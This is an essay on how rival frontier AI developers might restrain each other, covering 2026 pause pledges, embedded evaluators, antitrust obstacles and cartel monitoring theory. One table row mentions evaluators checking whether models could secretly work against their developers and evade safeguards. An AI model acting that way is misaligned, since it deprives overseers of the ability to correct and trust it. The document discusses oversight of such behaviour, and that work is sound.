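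Rivals also cannot tell which release would trigger the clause, since OpenAI decides what counts as high-risk and comparable. In practice, the clause mostly lets OpenAI keep up with rivals without breaking its own policy. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI said in August 2026 it was rewriting the framework, so the clause may not last.

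In February 2026, Semafor reported that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. This protects Anthropic from losing its place to a less careful company, but it doesn't punish rivals for racing. If one catches up, Anthropic just won't pause. Anthropic may also seldom have a significant lead, since Amodei says the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

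*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes a more promising offer that Anthropic made in June. "We expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", the company wrote, if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so too. This offer fits a trust dilemma, but one refusal could prevent the pause. If five developers were each independently 80% likely to agree, the chance that all five would agree is only 33%. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei has since called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might get ahead.

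Both companies have nevertheless held back on their own. Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company has paused internal training and held back one model, GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. Meanwhile, Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Such delays may set an example, but they do not penalise a company that ignores it.

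### The pledges of 2026

In an essay of 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei proposed three steps to get rivals to hold back together. Developers would first give outside evaluators continuing access like an employee's. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress, and finally their governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian states. He wrote that evaluators could check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company did what it claimed (quoted in The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*). Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else.

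Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would take the same step, and Musk wrote "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither endorsed the whole plan. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk added that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them might make released products safer, but it would widen the gap between the capabilities companies have and those outsiders can see.

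On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to AP, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, so a company that broke it would face no legal penalty, but would risk its reputation and perhaps the president's goodwill.

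OpenAI's promise narrowed as the company worked out the details. Later in September it said evaluators would get access in proportion to agreed questions, within limits set by law, security and intellectual property (Punto Informatico, *OpenAI permetterà la valutazione dei modelli a terze parti*). On 16 November it signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, four organisations that study AI models. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the terms for three of them.

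| Assessor | Task | Limits or terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | To check whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| METR | To look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error | It sets its own priorities within the agreed run and access |
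| Goodfire | To study the inner workings of models during training | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so, and readers would then at least know roughly what information is missing.

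Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements and the choice of assessors, but says the agreements fall short of the access Altman promised. An assessor with an agreed question usually cannot wander into a project that nobody has thought to ask about, as an employee can. He also notes that OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord, without mentioning Altman's earlier, stronger promise. In his later article, he writes that the laboratories in general have not provided fully employee-like access, because they have intellectual property to protect. METR's heavily redacted report on Anthropic reflects the same concern, although ETV Bharat notes that METR's work was separate from Anthropic's pledge on embedded evaluators.

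These pledges spread by imitation. Amodei made his first and Altman followed within hours, but neither said what he would do if the other fell short. Anthropic could restrict its own evaluators in a tit-for-tat response to OpenAI's narrower terms, but that would hardly hurt OpenAI, and the public would know less about both companies. A better penalty would hurt the company that broke its word. For example, large customers could refuse to buy from developers without independent evaluators.

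### Why an agreement to slow down may be illegal

Altman could match Amodei's first step without an agreement between their companies, but the second step requires one, which American competition law may forbid. The Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms, but they condemn a few kinds without hearing the justification. These include agreements between competitors to limit output, and a joint pause in developing and releasing AI models looks much like one.

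Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett propose a scheme in which a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities stops work on it and notifies the other developers, who stop work on similar models until everyone knows how to proceed safely. Felstead explains that the legal risk is small if each company decides for itself whether to stop, but much greater if the companies make a formal agreement. Separate contracts with a shared auditor are easier to defend than a formal agreement, but one company's failed test would still halt another company's work.

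The features that would make such a pause effective would also make it easier to prosecute. Commitments, notices, inspections and penalties for cheating would all be evidence of an agreement and its terms. A vague understanding would be legally safer but easier to break. The companies could not safely agree to shut out a cheater either, because competition law also restricts joint boycotts.

Safety may not be an accepted defence in an antitrust case. In 1978 an engineering association argued before the Supreme Court that it forbade its members to bid against each other on price because price competition would lead to dangerous work. The court rejected this as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks judges might be more lenient where the danger is catastrophic and falls mainly on people outside any transaction. But a company's lawyers also have to consider years of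 litigation, triple damages, and state prosecutors who are not bound by a federal promise of leniency. In his longer paper, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), he argues that fear of such scrutiny may deter even collaboration that is clearly beneficial.

Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* finds that existing exemptions for joint research offer only partial protection. The law firm expects a court to be more lenient with companies that fund safety research together but set their own development timetables. However, this arrangement would not restrain the race between them. Amodei has asked for government mediation or a waiver of competition law. Felstead argues that a statute requiring developers to stop at specified thresholds would be simpler, because companies would not be conspiring by obeying it.

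### Whether joint restraint would entrench the leaders

Critics suspect that the leading companies want protection from competitors. Aidan Gomez, who founded the smaller developer Cohere, asks whether a few dominant companies should set safety standards for everyone. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, says that companies that want to slow down can simply do so. Hindustan Times' *Making AI safer is not impossible* reports both objections. Sacks is right that a company can slow down alone, but that would not slow its rivals, which is the reason to seek an agreement.

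The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* makes the charge in more detail. Training ever larger models is expensive, and the leaders could spend less if none of them feared being overtaken by another. New companies would struggle with the cost of compliance, while governments might come to rely on the established suppliers too much to let them fail. The article also questions the independence of evaluators, and says that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to serve as an evaluator. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes a similar objection made on China's behalf by the state media outlet Global Times, which calls Amodei's plan an attempt to preserve Washington's "monopolistic hegemony".

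Even if the leading companies held back partly to save money, the danger could still be real. The savings would make their restraint more stable, since each company would have less reason to cheat. But they would also make the companies less willing to end the restraint once it was safe, and give smaller developers more reason not to join.

Whether a rule entrenches the leading companies depends on its design. If a rule forbids anyone to train a model above a certain size, and two companies already have models of that size, a third can still catch up with them. If the rule instead forbids each company to exceed its own current best model, the leaders keep their lead. Fixed compliance costs have a similar but smaller effect. A $20 million audit is 0.1% of revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion, and 20% for one that takes in $100 million.

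### What cartels teach about secret cheating

Like rival AI companies, members of a cartel have to restrain each other without a court to enforce their agreement, and economists have studied how they do it. George Stigler argued in *A Theory of Oligopoly* (1964) that a cartel's main difficulty is catching members who secretly cut prices. A member that loses an unusual number of customers may suspect a rival of cheating, but customers also leave for other reasons. If each customer has a 10% chance of leaving in a year, a company with 100 customers expects to lose ten, and would lose 20 or more by chance about once in 500 years. A company with ten customers expects to lose one, and would lose two or more by chance in about one year out of four.

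AI developers are closer to the company with ten customers, because each sees only a few major releases from any rival in a year. If one of those models is surprisingly good, the rival may have broken an agreement or may have had a good idea. AI developers can also hide cheating more easily than cartel members can. A secret discount has to reach a customer, who may mention it to others, but a company can train and use a model internally without telling anyone outside.

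In 1984, Edward Green and Robert Porter examined what cartel members can do if they can't observe whether others are cheating. In their model, companies agree to limit output and can see only the market price, which falls if someone cheats but also if demand is weak. They limit output until the price drops below an agreed level, fight a price war for a fixed time, and then limit output again. Nobody cheats, because cheating would make a price war more likely. But price wars still break out whenever demand is weak enough, and the companies have to fight them even though they know that nobody has cheated, because cheating would become profitable if they ignored low prices.

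The prisoner's dilemma payoffs used before (5 for cheating alone, 3 for mutual restraint and 1 for mutual cheating) can show what this would mean for AI developers. Let *h* be the chance of an alarm in a round when one company cheats, and *f* the chance of a false alarm when nobody does. After an alarm, all race for *K* rounds and then return to restraint. With these payoffs, restraint holds if

1 − δ<sup>*K*</sup> ≥ (1 − δ) / [δ(*h* − 2*f*)].

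| Quality of monitoring, with δ = 0.9 | Shortest race that deters cheating | Share of time that honest companies spend racing |
|---|---|---|
| *h* = 0.5, *f* = 0.1 | 5 rounds | 33% |
| *h* = 0.9, *f* = 0.02 | 2 rounds | 4% |

In the first row, a false alarm comes after ten rounds of restraint on average, so companies that never cheat still race for five rounds out of every fifteen. Evaluators that all the companies trusted could bring them closer to the second row. METR has worked inside Anthropic and has agreed to assess OpenAI, so it might one day tell each company whether the other is keeping a promise, without revealing the other's methods. The calculation assumes that restraint can resume after a race, which would be false if one company gained a permanent lead during the race.

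The American Conservative also compares Amodei's plan to the American railway cartel, which lobbied for the publication of freight rates so that no member could offer secret rebates. Openness did help to enforce that kind of agreement, and it could do the same among AI companies. This is a good reason to restrict what evaluators pass between companies. For example, they could report whether a company had tested a model as promised, but not disclose its prices, customers or launch dates.

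### What governments can supply

Governments can permit an agreement that would otherwise be illegal and apply it to companies that refuse to join. They can also demand records and punish a cheater without relying on its competitors to resume racing. In the example, a company gains 2 more by being the only one to cheat than by showing restraint. If inspectors catch 40% of cheating, a fine of more than 5 deters even a company that ignores later rounds. Renewed racing could not deter such a company. The government would have to collect the fine before becoming dependent on the offender's systems.

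The heads of the leading laboratories want different kinds of enforcer, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Amodei wants a federal agency that could block a model's release, as aviation regulators can ground an aircraft. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind prefers an industry-funded standards body under federal oversight, which would begin with voluntary reviews. Altman proposes an international forum led by the United States. Hassabis's proposed body comes closest to letting rivals police each other, and it would need the most protection against capture by the companies funding it.

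Amodei's second essay, published on 30 November, set out five elements of a law, including audited risk assessments, embedded evaluators and a speed limit on AI that helps to build its successors. Anthropic already waits 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on future models, except for safety work, and Amodei wants Congress to require everyone to wait 60 to 90 days. A company that waited 90 days alone could lose a three-month lead, but it would keep that lead if all its rivals waited too. OpenAI made a similar case the same day. It called for shared capability thresholds, which developers could pass only with evidence of safety, so that cautious companies would not suffer commercially, according to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*.

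A legal duty's effect depends on its enforcement. Mowshowitz doubts that a law could define risk reports tightly enough to stop a determined company from getting around it, and notes that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with a Californian law while keeping its own separate policy. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that Amodei says a lot about aligning AI but doesn't discuss aligning the officials who would control it. A regulator with the power to halt one company's research could use that power to favour another company.

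The American government has shown little interest in the task. In September Trump dismissed the idea of a slowdown, saying that only China would gain from it, and two weeks later he signed an accord that leaves the companies to police themselves. Congress could replace the accord with binding rules, but they would not directly govern a developer that did all its work in China. To address this, Amodei proposes restricting China's access to advanced chips and chip-making equipment, which would protect the American companies' lead whether or not they kept their promises.
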